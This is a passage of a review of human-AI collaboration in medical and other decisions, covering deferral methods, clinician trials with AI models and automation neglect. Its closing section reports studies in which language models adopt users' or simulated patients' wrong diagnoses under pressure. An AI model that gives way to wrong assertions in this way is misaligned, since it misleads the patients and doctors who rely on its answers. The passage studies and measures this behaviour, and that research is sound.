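Joint training has the realizable consistency that Mao and colleagues wanted for deferral, but the researchers have not proved that it is consistent in the ordinary sense. They also had to train f and g separately for a while first, because otherwise joint training could end up training only one of them.

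### Results with synthetic and real expert data

The first test used synthetic data with four features. A decision tree that received two of them simulated the expert, and a small network received the other two. When the system could ask about more than half of the cases, both versions of Learning to Ask did much better than deferral. With expert input on every case, the enriched predictor was roughly 20% more accurate than the simulated expert.

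Joint training beat deferral at every budget, but sequential training did worse than deferral when requests were limited to 30% of cases or fewer. Its first stage trains g without any penalty for requests. The second stage then relies too heavily on g, and f underfits. In the X-ray experiment described next, adding a penalty of 0.2 per request during training raised the accuracy of sequential training by up to about 16%, with the largest gain when requests were made for one case in ten.

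The researchers took real expert data from about 4,400 chest X-rays. At least three physicians had checked each one for a nodule or mass, clouding of the lung, a collapsed lung and a fracture, and the system had to decide whether the X-ray was free of all four. To simulate a single expert, they drew each finding at random according to the share of physicians who had reported it. If two out of three physicians had seen a nodule, the simulated expert had a two-in-three chance of reporting it.

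When this expert supplied only a verdict, healthy or not, Learning to Ask did no better than deferral, and no method did much better than the expert alone. The researchers then gave the enriched predictor the four shares themselves. It was then up to about 5% more accurate than deferral, with the largest gain when the system asked about 90% of cases. It beat both the expert alone and the model alone only when it asked about at least 95% of cases, which would save the physicians almost no work.

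The comparison also gives Learning to Ask an advantage, because the four shares pool the opinions of at least three physicians, while the deferral system had one simulated expert. Deferring to a majority of the same physicians might have closed much of the gap. Those physicians judged the same images as the model, so the experiment doesn't test the situation that motivated the method, in which the expert knows something missing from the model's data.

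### Handing over single concepts

Learning to Ask requests the same kind of input in every case. A more selective system could request input only on the findings it is likely to get wrong. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving each concept in a concept bottleneck model its own "defer" option.

For a knee X-ray, such a model might predict nine findings and ask the radiologist about the tenth. It would then compute the grade from all ten, or defer the grade as well. The training loss sums a deferral loss for each concept and one for the final answer, with a penalty for each deferral. The model therefore learns to defer a concept only where the expert's advantage on it exceeds the penalty. This allows for experts who are unreliable on particular concepts, as the language model was on the cartoon robots' knees.

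One test used the CIFAR-10H photographs with 16 concepts that couldn't separate every category. A deer and a cat, for instance, had the same concepts. The final labels came from the crowd workers, and a simulated expert who was always right supplied the concepts. With no fee for handing over, the results were:

| What the system could hand over | Pictures labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Concepts and the final answer | 98.4% |
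| The final answer, in an ordinary network without concepts | 94.7% |
| The final answer only | 91.9% |
| Concepts only | 90.7% |

The full system still made about 82% of the final decisions itself. Its advantage makes sense because correct concepts fix some errors, and a person can settle the cases the concepts leave open, such as deer and cats. With a high fee of 0.5, the system stopped getting useful help and its accuracy fell to 82.9%.

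Handing over concepts no longer helped when the simulated expert made mistakes about them. The annotators of the bird photographs had recorded how sure they were about each attribute, and the researchers used these ratings to simulate people who sometimes got the attributes wrong. A model that could ask these simulated people only for the species then did as well as one that could also ask them for attributes.

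Even so, the model could select useful attributes to query. In one photograph of a sparrow, grass partly covered the bird's underparts and its back was hardly visible. The model queried 5 of the 112 attributes. Although some of the simulated person's answers were wrong, they changed the model's prediction from the wrong species to the right one.

The method applies the same penalty for asking a person about one concept as for asking for the whole answer, although checking a bone spur should take less time than grading a knee. With more realistic penalties, handing over concepts might look better than it did here. *DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) also starts from concepts but chooses once per case whether the model decides alone, the person decides alone, or the two work together.

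### Choosing what the expert gets to see

A system can also give information to the expert. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that chooses which expert makes the final decision and what extra information that expert receives. In a hospital, it might decide which physician should see a patient and whether to order a blood test first.

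The best rule calculates the expected error of every pairing of an expert with a source of information, including no extra information, adds the fees, and picks the pairing with the lowest total. Suppose one physician errs on 20% of such patients without the blood test and 18% with it, while a second errs on 25% without it and 10% with it. The physicians charge the same, and the test costs as much as 0.05 errors. The first physician's best total is 0.20, without the test. The second's is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, with the test, so the system should choose her and order the test. An ordinary deferral rule would pick the first physician because it compares the two without the test.

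Ideally, a system would learn these error rates from the results of every test for every past patient, but collecting them would be expensive. The researchers instead use one expert without extra information as a reference, since they know for every training case whether that expert was right. Suppose another pairing errs on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and on 60% of those it gets wrong. If the reference is wrong 20% of the time, the pairing's error rate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20. Cases without test results still improve the estimate of how often the reference is wrong.

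Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on checking factual claims, where the extra information was passages found by a search engine, and on detecting fraud, where it was details such as the payment method or device. The method had the lowest average cost, counting errors and fees, at every fee they tried. It beat the nearest alternative by small margins, for example 0.576 against 0.584 at one setting for claims and 0.253 against 0.258 at one setting for fraud. When the number of purchased items of information was the same, buying some sources for many training cases usually worked better than buying all sources for a few.

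This design addresses the objection to the triage proof, because the system can show the physician what she needs. But every "expert" in these tests was a language model or another prediction program. The fact-checkers made less effort after seeing a confident prediction, which software doesn't do, so the value of extra information could be quite different with people.

### Correcting the expert's answer

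So far the expert has corrected or replaced the model, but the model can also correct the expert. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather forecaster who tracks daily temperature changes well but always predicts too high. Under ordinary deferral, her forecasts may be too inaccurate to justify consulting her. If the system subtracts her usual error, they become useful.

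In each round, the system either uses its own prediction, h, or pays an expert for an answer, M. Before paying, it settles on a correction formula Δ, and the final prediction is

M + Δ(M − h)

where the size of the correction can depend on how far the expert disagrees with the system. Suppose the system predicts 14°, the expert says 19°, and the formula gives −2 for a disagreement of 5 degrees. The final prediction is 17°. In the experiments the formula was a cubic polynomial, so it could remove a constant bias and also shrink or stretch large disagreements.

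The system has to learn the formula while it is deciding which expert to ask. A useful expert can look poor in the early rounds only because the correction isn't finished, and if the system stops asking that expert, it can't finish the correction. Saketos and colleagues faced a similar problem. Here, the system estimates how much of the past error could come from unfinished corrections and favours experts whose value is still uncertain. Montreuil and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the average extra loss per round, compared with a policy that knows the best expert and correction in advance, shrinks towards zero.

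The researchers compared the method with seven others that use experts' answers unchanged, on one synthetic data stream and three of weather records. Its total cost was between 1.7% and 7.3% lower than that of the best alternative. When the fee on one weather stream rose fifty-fold, the share of rounds in which the method paid an expert fell from 96% to 0.1%. A simpler routing rule, given the same ability to correct answers, did as well as the method on three of the four streams. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the corrections rather than the choice of expert.

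The experts were simulated sensors and forecasting programs, and medicine differs from weather in ways that affect the method. The method requires the true outcome after every round, which may take months to learn for a patient. It also assumes that consulting an expert doesn't affect the outcome, which is true of the weather, but a physician's urgency rating changes how soon the patient gets treatment. A physician who learns that the system lowers her ratings may also start to inflate them.

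### Spending expert effort on part of a case

*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) starts from a situation where the AI has already assessed every part of a case, and looks for the parts on which a person's opinion would add most. For each factor, such as the originality of a research paper, the rule multiplies two quantities:

value of asking = (effect of the person's judgement on the outcome)² × (variance in her judgement that the AI's scores can't predict)

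Suppose one factor has an effect of 0.8 and an unpredictable variance of 0.1, so the value of asking about it is 0.064. A second factor has an effect of 0.5 and an unpredictable variance of 0.5, so the value of asking about it is 0.125. The system should ask about the second factor, even though the first has a larger effect, because the AI already predicts most of what the person would say about the first.

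The experiment used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Three language models each scored the papers on ten aspects. The researchers then used a language model to extract the human reviewers' opinions on the same aspects from their reviews. They also predicted the reviewers' average score. The table shows the average error for one of the models, GPT-5-mini, on a scale from 1 to 10.

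| Basis for the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| The model's own overall score | 1.87 |
| The model's scores on the ten aspects | 0.70 |
| Reviewers' opinions on all ten aspects | 0.481 |
| The model's scores plus reviewers' opinions on three aspects | 0.475 |

Three human opinions were therefore enough to match the full set of ten. The model's overall scores were nearly useless for rejecting papers, because it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 that the conference had turned down. Its scores on separate aspects were still informative when combined using learned weights.

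The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. A fixed list of those three did just as well, and rules that adapted to each paper did slightly worse. Asking about the aspects where the AI and the reviewer seemed most likely to disagree worked badly, because many disagreements are about aspects that hardly affect the score. A short standard list of questions might also work well in a hospital, though adapting the list to each patient could be worthwhile if the factors were finer-grained than these ten.

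The result is probably optimistic, because the opinions and the target score came from the same reviews. When the researchers used one reviewer's opinions to predict the other reviewers' average score, three aspects gave 89% to 94% of the improvement from all ten, down from 94% to 98%. Single reviewers are also inconsistent. One reviewer's opinions on all ten aspects predicted the average score less well than the AI's scores combined with two of those opinions.

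At the budgets tested, the rule never selected questions about ethics. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed ethics, so the rule had almost no variation to work with, even though an ethical problem might be serious in the rare paper that had one. *When Should Humans Step In?* recommends that the people in charge name such factors in advance and always have a person judge them. A triage department could do this for questions about suicidal thoughts.

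The paper makes no claim about how much time reviewers save, because a reviewer has to read the whole submission to judge even three aspects of it. How much time a physician saves depends on the question. She can find out in seconds whether a patient takes blood thinners, but she has to go and see the patient to say how ill they look.

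## Trials with real people correcting and overriding models

A simulated expert always answers, and usually answers correctly, but a busy clinician may leave the model's findings unchanged, change the wrong one, or change several out of curiosity. She may also overrule the model when it is right.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) describe their two experiments in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* as the first in which people worked on a shared task with a concept bottleneck model and could correct it.

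### Sliders for skin lesions and playing cards

In one experiment, 12 dermatology clinicians, from trainees to consultants, each diagnosed ten photographs of either a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). A model predicted 22 visible features, such as "plaque" and "scale", and then whether the lesion was malignant. Clinicians could adjust each feature with a slider, which made the model recompute its diagnosis. The model was right on 88% of its test images but on only seven of these ten.

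The other experiment had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who each played 15 games of blackjack. Players try to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. After a first game without help, participants got suggested moves from a model that read the cards from an image. On test hands, an accurate version of the model picked the move recommended by a published strategy guide 98.9% of the time. An inaccurate version, trained on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens, did so 81.3% of the time. Some players saw only the suggestion. Others also saw what the model had read, such as the total of their hand, and half of all players had sliders to correct it.

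People corrected the models sparingly. Seven of the 12 clinicians made a total of 93 changes, on 32 of the 120 diagnoses. Of the 52 players with sliders, 23 used them, making 243 changes on 60 moves in 728 games. Furby and colleagues classed 45 of the clinicians' changes and 160 of the players' as exploratory rather than corrections, because the person chose an in-between value or changed the same feature more than once.

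Even so, the findings mostly got better. In the skin experiment and with the inaccurate blackjack model, precision (the share of features marked present that really were) and recall (the share of features really present that the model or person had marked) rose or held steady. But the skin model's diagnoses were about as accurate after one to three changes as before. The inaccurate blackjack model's suggestions held level or improved, while the accurate model's got worse, slightly at first and then sharply. Too few players made enough changes to measure the later drop well.

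### Why better findings can leave the answer wrong

Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. A small made-up formula shows how that can happen. Suppose the label predictor uses three features and calls a lesion malignant if the score is above 0.5:

score = 0.5 + 0.4 × dark colour − 0.1 × scale − 0.1 × plaque

The lesion is a harmless dark growth, and the model has missed both the scale and the plaque, so it gives a malignancy score of 0.9. The clinician corrects the two findings by setting both to 1. Every finding is now right, but the score only falls to 0.7, which still means "malignant". The model gives dark colour too much weight, and no slider changes that weight, so the clinician has to override the diagnosis.

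The clinicians' own diagnoses fit this explanation. On the 32 images where they changed something, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 21 times and with its final diagnosis 21 times. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model mostly did not depend on the concepts that people chose to adjust.

Accuracy can fall for several reasons. When a model is already right on 98.9% of hands, there is almost no room for improvement, so an experimental or mistaken change is likely to do harm. A partial correction can also produce an impossible hand. If a player lowers the total to 8 but leaves in place the model's prediction that he holds an ace worth 11, the label predictor receives a combination that did not occur in training. Some players also followed their own strategies, so a good suggestion may have looked wrong to them, and they may have "corrected" cards that the model had read properly.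 With the accurate model, changes did lower the precision of the findings.

The next table shows the share of moves on which the players' own choice, made after seeing the model's output, matched the strategy guide's recommendation. It excludes groups that also saw heat maps of the image.

| What the player had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
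| Suggestion and the model's findings | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| The same with sliders, which the player never used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| The same with sliders, which the player used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| *Model alone, on test hands* | *98.9%* | *81.3%* |

Showing people the findings made them significantly more accurate, while using the sliders did not. The 84.3% in the last column is weak evidence for the sliders because it comes from the few players who chose to use them. It is higher than the inaccurate model's 81.3% and the 74.4% that players scored in their first game, but everybody had the least practice in that game.

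Clinicians who used the sliders had an accuracy of 78.6%, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. With 12 people, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. It also had no group of clinicians working without the model, so it can't show whether the model helped them.

Corrections by real people have worked elsewhere. Furby and colleagues cite an earlier system that recommended documents based on a list of concepts describing the user. When users edited the list, the recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. Those users had two advantages that a dermatologist lacks. They were correcting statements about their own interests, on which they could hardly be wrong, and the documents they wanted followed fairly directly from the list.

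### Radiologists who receive a second opinion

A clinician who can only overrule the model has to decide how much weight to give its output relative to her own judgement. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well 227 professional radiologists do this.

The radiologists read old chest X-rays of 324 patients from Stanford's hospitals. They saw each X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities for various conditions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They gave their own probability for each condition and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that receives only the X-ray.

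Because radiologists differ a lot in skill, one part of the experiment had each of 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four experimental conditions. The readings were at least two weeks apart so that the radiologists would forget the AI's earlier predictions. Most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists, who had the X-ray and the patient's history.

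By that standard, the AI did better than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists'. It also made the radiologists about 4% slower. Seeing the clinical history moved their probabilities 4% closer to the specialists'.

The average effect of zero combines gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. They also got worse on cases where, without the AI, they had been confident that nothing was there. A cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and the participants did about as well as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the X-rays, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

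### Two mistakes in weighing the advice

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula about odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some number. The formula is

log(odds with the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds without the AI)

where the strength is the number by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. Somebody who combines everything correctly has b = d = 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on their own. The researchers call this *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias.

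Radiologists got worse because they counted some of the evidence twice. They look at the same X-ray as the AI, so they have already taken into account much of what it reacts to. The formula fitted the data best when the researchers assumed that radiologists ignored this overlap and treated the prediction as independent evidence. Giving good advice too little weight wastes some of it, but can't explain the decline, because a person who does only that still moves part of the way in the right direction.

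Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20% because of a faint shadow, and the AI has responded to the same shadow. On its own, the AI's prediction would multiply the odds by 4. But she has already counted the shadow, so the prediction should leave her estimate at 20%. If she treats it as new evidence at full weight, her estimate rises to 50%, while with the weights the radiologists used, it rises to about 30%. Her distrust limits the error from double counting, and a hospital that simply told its radiologists to trust the AI more could make such cases worse.

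Double counting can push a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and an X-ray shows a large, obvious patch. On images like that, the AI usually gives a probability of 60% when the condition is present. If it gives 30%, that is evidence against the condition, and the radiologist should lower her estimate. If she compares the 30% with the 10% instead, she will raise it. In the experiment, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates where correctly combining the evidence would have lowered them.

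Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, build a general theory around the same mistake. They define a measure of how much the person's knowledge overlaps with the AI's. From this measure and the AI's ability, they work out when advice improves or impairs the person's decisions.

### The case for giving each case to one or the other

Agarwal and colleagues compared three arrangements for every level of the AI's prediction: the AI decides, a radiologist decides without seeing the prediction, or a radiologist decides after seeing it. They added up the cost of the errors and of the radiologist's time. In most cases the best choice was the AI alone or the radiologist alone. Radiologists are useful because they can use the patient's history. Showing them the prediction usually isn't worthwhile, because it saves no time and they misuse it. This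 is deferral with a routing rule based on the AI's output, much like CoDoC, except that the radiologist sometimes does better if the hospital hides that output from her.

The conclusion holds only if radiologists keep making these mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would give many more cases to a radiologist with the AI's help. All of them had read about the AI's track record and seen 50 examples of its output. That evidently wasn't enough training, but more might be. About 48% of the radiologists improved on average with the AI. The form of the advice may matter too. The software in the MASAI trial, which seemed to help radiologists, marked suspicious spots. A radiologist can look at a marked spot and judge it, but when the AI gives her a probability, she can only guess how much of the evidence behind it she has already counted.

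A program could also combine the radiologists' judgments with the AI's. The researchers fed each radiologist's probability and the AI's into a simple statistical formula, which achieved an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. This is close to Learning to Ask, with real radiologists supplying the input. The researchers fitted the formula to the experiment's own data, which slightly inflates its score. They also warn that people might answer strategically if they knew how a program would use their answers. For example, a radiologist who expects the AI's estimate to outweigh hers could report 99% when she means 80%.

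Two of the same economists, with Alexander Wolitzky, later ran the fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI too little weight (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*). Their method measures how accurate people are at each level of the AI's prediction and uses those measurements to forecast how a policy will perform, without addressing why people misjudge advice. To test the forecasts, they planned a second round in which 2,000 new participants would each assess eight claims under every arrangement. They report that the forecasts were accurate. In fact-checking, unlike in radiology, the best policy was to show people the AI's prediction on the cases they handled.

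### AI Consult in Nairobi

Experiments with old cases can't show what happens to patients. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a system called AI Consult during ordinary consultations. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often has no senior colleague to ask.

AI Consult sends the patient's record, without the name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whenever the clinical officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis. The model returns green for no concerns, yellow for advice that the officer may open, or red for a serious problem. She must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can then ignore it. If she changes the record, the model assesses it again and may return a different colour. She can supply a missing fact and get a new assessment, as in a one-case correction, and she still makes the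 decision.

Michigan Public (2026) describes one consultation in which AI Consult helped. An officer named Njeri listened to an infant's heart and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a congenital defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited AI Consult. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

Penda first gave the system to a randomly chosen half of its officers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluates that rollout. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate, later trial.

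| | Rollout | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Clinical officers | 106 | 103 |
| Size | nearly 40,000 visits, of which physicians rated 5,666 | 9,347 patients analysed |
| Main measure | errors visible in the notes | treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | failure in 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without |
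| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

The trial's raw percentages slightly favour the officers without AI, but the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. This interval corresponds to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

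Fewer errors would not necessarily produce healthier patients, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. With a failure rate of 2%, there was little to improve, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of that rate. The measure of errors is also weak, since two physicians who rated the same visit in the rollout agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. In both studies the raters judged what the officer had written down. The trial found better notes, with 74% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, but officers could copy the system's suggestions into the record, so the notes may reflect better care or only better writing.

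Penda also worked hard to get officers to use AI Consult. In the first month of the rollout, officers who had it left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as officers without it would have. Penda then appointed peer champions, coached individual officers, and told each of them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. The trial added no such incentives.

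OpenAI paid for the evaluation of the rollout, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and employed several of its authors. OpenAI had no role in the trial's design or analysis, but it had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance for building AI Consult. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda. The study with more commercial involvement reported the more favourable result, but the two studies measured such different things that this difference alone is weak evidence of bias.

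### A copilot for kidney disease and risky pregnancies

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare, which they built and which the participating hospitals in China already use. It estimates the risk of death within a year for patients on long-term dialysis and the risk of premature birth for women expecting more than one baby. It shows the risk as a curve over past visits, ranks the measurements that contributed most, and adds a summary written by a language model. Clinicians can examine the prediction in detail and then give their own.

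Sixteen clinicians took part, 13 in kidney medicine and three in obstetrics, including two nurses and two medical students. Each assessed five past cases with AICare and five from a plain summary of the same records. The researchers deliberately included cases on which the model was wrong. With AICare, the clinicians reported significantly less mental effort and significantly more confidence. They took about the same time per case, 118 seconds with AICare and 113 with the summary.

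Zhu and colleagues analysed accuracy only for the eight clinicians at one hospital. These clinicians gave 29 correct answers out of 40 (72.5%) with AICare and 25 out of 40 (62.5%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain in confidence is therefore better established than any gain in accuracy, which is a concern in a tool for predicting deaths.

Screen recordings from 12 of the clinicians showed how they checked the predictions. Senior clinicians inspected individual points on the risk curve about twice per case, and junior clinicians about 0.6 times. The difference was statistically significant, although only three of the 12 were juniors.

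### Accepting wrong output

On the ten skin images, when clinicians didn't use the sliders, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images. When they used the sliders, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that people over-trusted the model unless they interacted with it. A simpler explanation is that clinicians used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model.

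The same data allow a rougher but more direct estimate of how often clinicians shared the model's mistakes. The model was wrong on three images, and the 12 clinicians made 36 diagnoses of those images in total. Given how often the clinicians were right and how often they agreed with the model, they must have shared its mistake in about half of those 36. Some would have made the same mistake without the model, since an image that misleads a model can also mislead a doctor. Furby and colleagues cite another image-labelling study in which people often agreed with a model whether or not it was right. Letting people direct the model's attention to parts of the image didn't help. They labelled 72.7% of images correctly, compared with 73.6% for people who saw fixed predictions.

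Sliders may add a risk of false confirmation. A blackjack player can keep adjusting the cards until the model suggests the move he already had in mind, and then feel that it has confirmed his judgement. A radiologist could do the same with a list of findings. In blackjack, players who used sliders agreed with the model's original suggestion on 46 of 60 moves and with its final suggestion on 50.

A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from Agweyu and colleagues' trial in Nairobi and judged 918 of them safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The panel found the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 289 of these, the officer took only part of the advice, since only 427 alerts were either ignored or fully followed. Officers seem to have rejected good advice, or followed only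 part of it, far more often than they followed bad advice, which could hardly have happened more than 42 times in this sample.

The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight on average. Automation bias is still a concern, because an average can hide people who give the AI too much weight, and a single accepted error can be serious. But underweighting the AI was the larger problem in both studies, and training hospital staff only to distrust the model would not address it.

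### Losing skill after routine use

An override protects patients only as long as the clinician can do the task without the model. Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on AI could erode skills, and cite a 2025 colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and others. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

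The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload in the later period could account for part of the drop. The drop is still worrying because the doctors were experienced and the later period began soon after the software arrived.

Korom and colleagues found signs that officers improved while using the AI. At the start of the rollout, 45% of visits in the AI group triggered a red alert on the officer's first attempt. By the end, 35% did. In the other group, where the system recorded alerts without showing them, the rate stayed between 45% and 50%. First attempts at treatment also improved in the AI group, so officers hadn't merely learned to fill in the vital signs.

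The timing of the help may explain why the results differ. The colonoscopy software marks a growth while the doctor is still searching, so she gets less practice at searching. AI Consult comments after the officer has made a decision, which is closer to how a teacher corrects homework. But Korom and colleagues measured officers who still had the system and knew it would check them, while Budzyń's team measured doctors working without it. Penda could easily run the missing test by hiding the alerts from its trained officers for a few weeks, still recording them, and seeing whether the officers' first attempts stayed good.

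### Overruling a model that is better than the clinician

Sometimes the person who can override a model is less accurate than the model. The blackjack players are the clearest example. If they had accepted every suggestion from the accurate model, they would have matched the strategy guide on about 99% of moves. When they saw only the suggestion, they matched the guide on 84.6%, so most of their departures from the model's advice were mistakes by the guide's standard.

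In a medical study by Zhu and colleagues, the AICare model was right on eight of the ten cases at the hospital where they measured accuracy, while clinicians who could see its predictions were right 72.5% of the time. The three junior clinicians gave 11 correct answers out of 15 without AICare and 9 with it, while the five senior clinicians gave 14 out of 25 without it and 20 with it. If this difference is real, the clinicians who most need help are the least able to use it, but the juniors' scores fell by only two answers, and neither group's change is statistically significant.

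In the radiology experiment, most participants would have come closer to the specialists by copying the AI's probabilities than by using their own judgement. This is a reason not to let every radiologist overrule the AI on every case, but it doesn't show that hospitals should remove the radiologists. At every level of the AI's prediction, they gave higher probabilities to patients who had the condition than to patients who didn't, so they knew something that the AI had missed. A hospital could let the 22% who outperformed the AI by themselves overrule it more freely, but it would have to test each radiologist against a panel of specialists to identify them. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit from its advice. Agarwal and colleagues cite later research in which radiologists with a realistic idea of their own accuracy gained the most.

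## Language models corrected in words, in memory and in internal states

The clinicians who worked with sliders could correct only 22 features of a skin lesion. A *large language model*, the kind of network behind chatbots, learns to continue text and has no such list. Its input is the whole conversation so far, so a doctor can type "she takes blood thinners" or "I think this is a blood clot in the lung", and the model computes its next answer from text that includes the sentence. The model's weights stay the same, so this is a one-case correction. It also seems to satisfy the assumption that experts can give their input in a form the model accepts.

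An expert's correction may not improve a language model's answer. A concept bottleneck model has to use whatever value the doctor enters, but a language model can ignore a right correction or accept a wrong one. Researchers call the tendency to go along with users *sycophancy*, and trace it partly to training that rewards the answers people prefer.

### Why one rate is not enough

Suppose a model diagnoses 100 patients and gets 80 right. A doctor disputes 20 of the diagnoses. Her diagnosis is right in 12 of these cases, and the model's is right in the other 8. If the model accepts all her corrections, it gains 12 right answers and loses 8, for a total of 84, the same as if she had overridden it. If it never changes its answer, the total stays at 80. If it accepts 90% of her right corrections and 25% of her wrong ones, it gains about 11 and loses 2, for a total of about 89.

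In this example, discussing a case with the model works better than overriding it only if the model accepts right corrections more often than wrong ones. An experiment therefore has to measure both rates. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) notes that studies of sycophancy have mostly counted abandoned right answers, a measure that gives a perfect score to a model that never changes its answer. *FIGS* (2026) describes the opposite problem in SycEval, a 2025 test with mathematical and medical questions, which reports changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong separately but counts both in its overall sycophancy rate.

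### Right and wrong suggestions about the same questions

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for 17 models. Each model first chose between a wrong answer to a medical question and "none of the above". If it chose "none of the above", the researchers suggested another answer, either right or wrong, and asked whether it would switch. The table gives the percentage of suggestions that four of the models accepted, and the average for all 17, on questions from the American medical licensing exam and on harder cases from medical journals.

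| Model | Exam, right suggestion | Exam, wrong suggestion | Journal, right suggestion | Journal, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.1 | 4.2 | 92.9 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 15.4 | 94.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.8 | 38.5 | 93.4 | 59.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 47.7 | 49.2 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| *Average of all 17* | *65.7* | *36.3* | *70.6* | *47.7* |

On the journal cases, GPT-4o accepted slightly more of the correct suggestions than GPT-5.2 did, but it also accepted more than half of the wrong ones. A test with only correct suggestions would therefore have favored GPT-4o, the worse model. Qwen 3 32B performed at about chance. Two smaller Qwen 3 models accepted suggestions at almost the same rates on every set of questions, so the cause may be how these models handle the "stick or switch" question rather than the medical content.

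Guo and colleagues offered the new answer neutrally, as an alternative to consider, but patients and doctors often insist. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) used a language model to play patients who repeated a belief about their illness three times without adding any symptoms. Nine models, including the one that played the patients, had to diagnose 1,391 cases and update their diagnoses after each message. When the belief was wrong but close to the truth, the models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations, compared with 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the belief was a disease that the researchers had invented, Gemma 3 27B adopted it in half of the conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

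When the simulated patient expressed doubt ("Are you sure?") without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 48% of these conversations, compared with 8% when the patient asked a neutral question.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the model least swayed by the simulated patients, whether they were right or wrong. On the exam cases, when the patient named the right disease, Claude Sonnet 5 moved from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 6.7% of all conversations, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 51.9%. But Claude Sonnet 5 started out wrong in only about 40% of conversations, compared with 71% for Llama. Of the conversations that began with a wrong diagnosis, a right correction fixed about 17% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 73% for Llama. When the patient held a wrong but plausible belief, Claude Sonnet 5 lost 21% of its right diagnoses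 and Llama lost 79%.

The 17% may understate how correctable Claude Sonnet 5 is. A program graded the diagnoses by comparing disease names, so it could have marked a correct diagnosis wrong because it was worded differently, leaving the patient nothing to correct. The simulated patients also behaved oddly at times. When the patient named the disease that Claude Sonnet 5 had already diagnosed, the model still switched to a different one in a quarter of these conversations. Manoranjan and colleagues suspect that some patients kept arguing even though they and the model already agreed.

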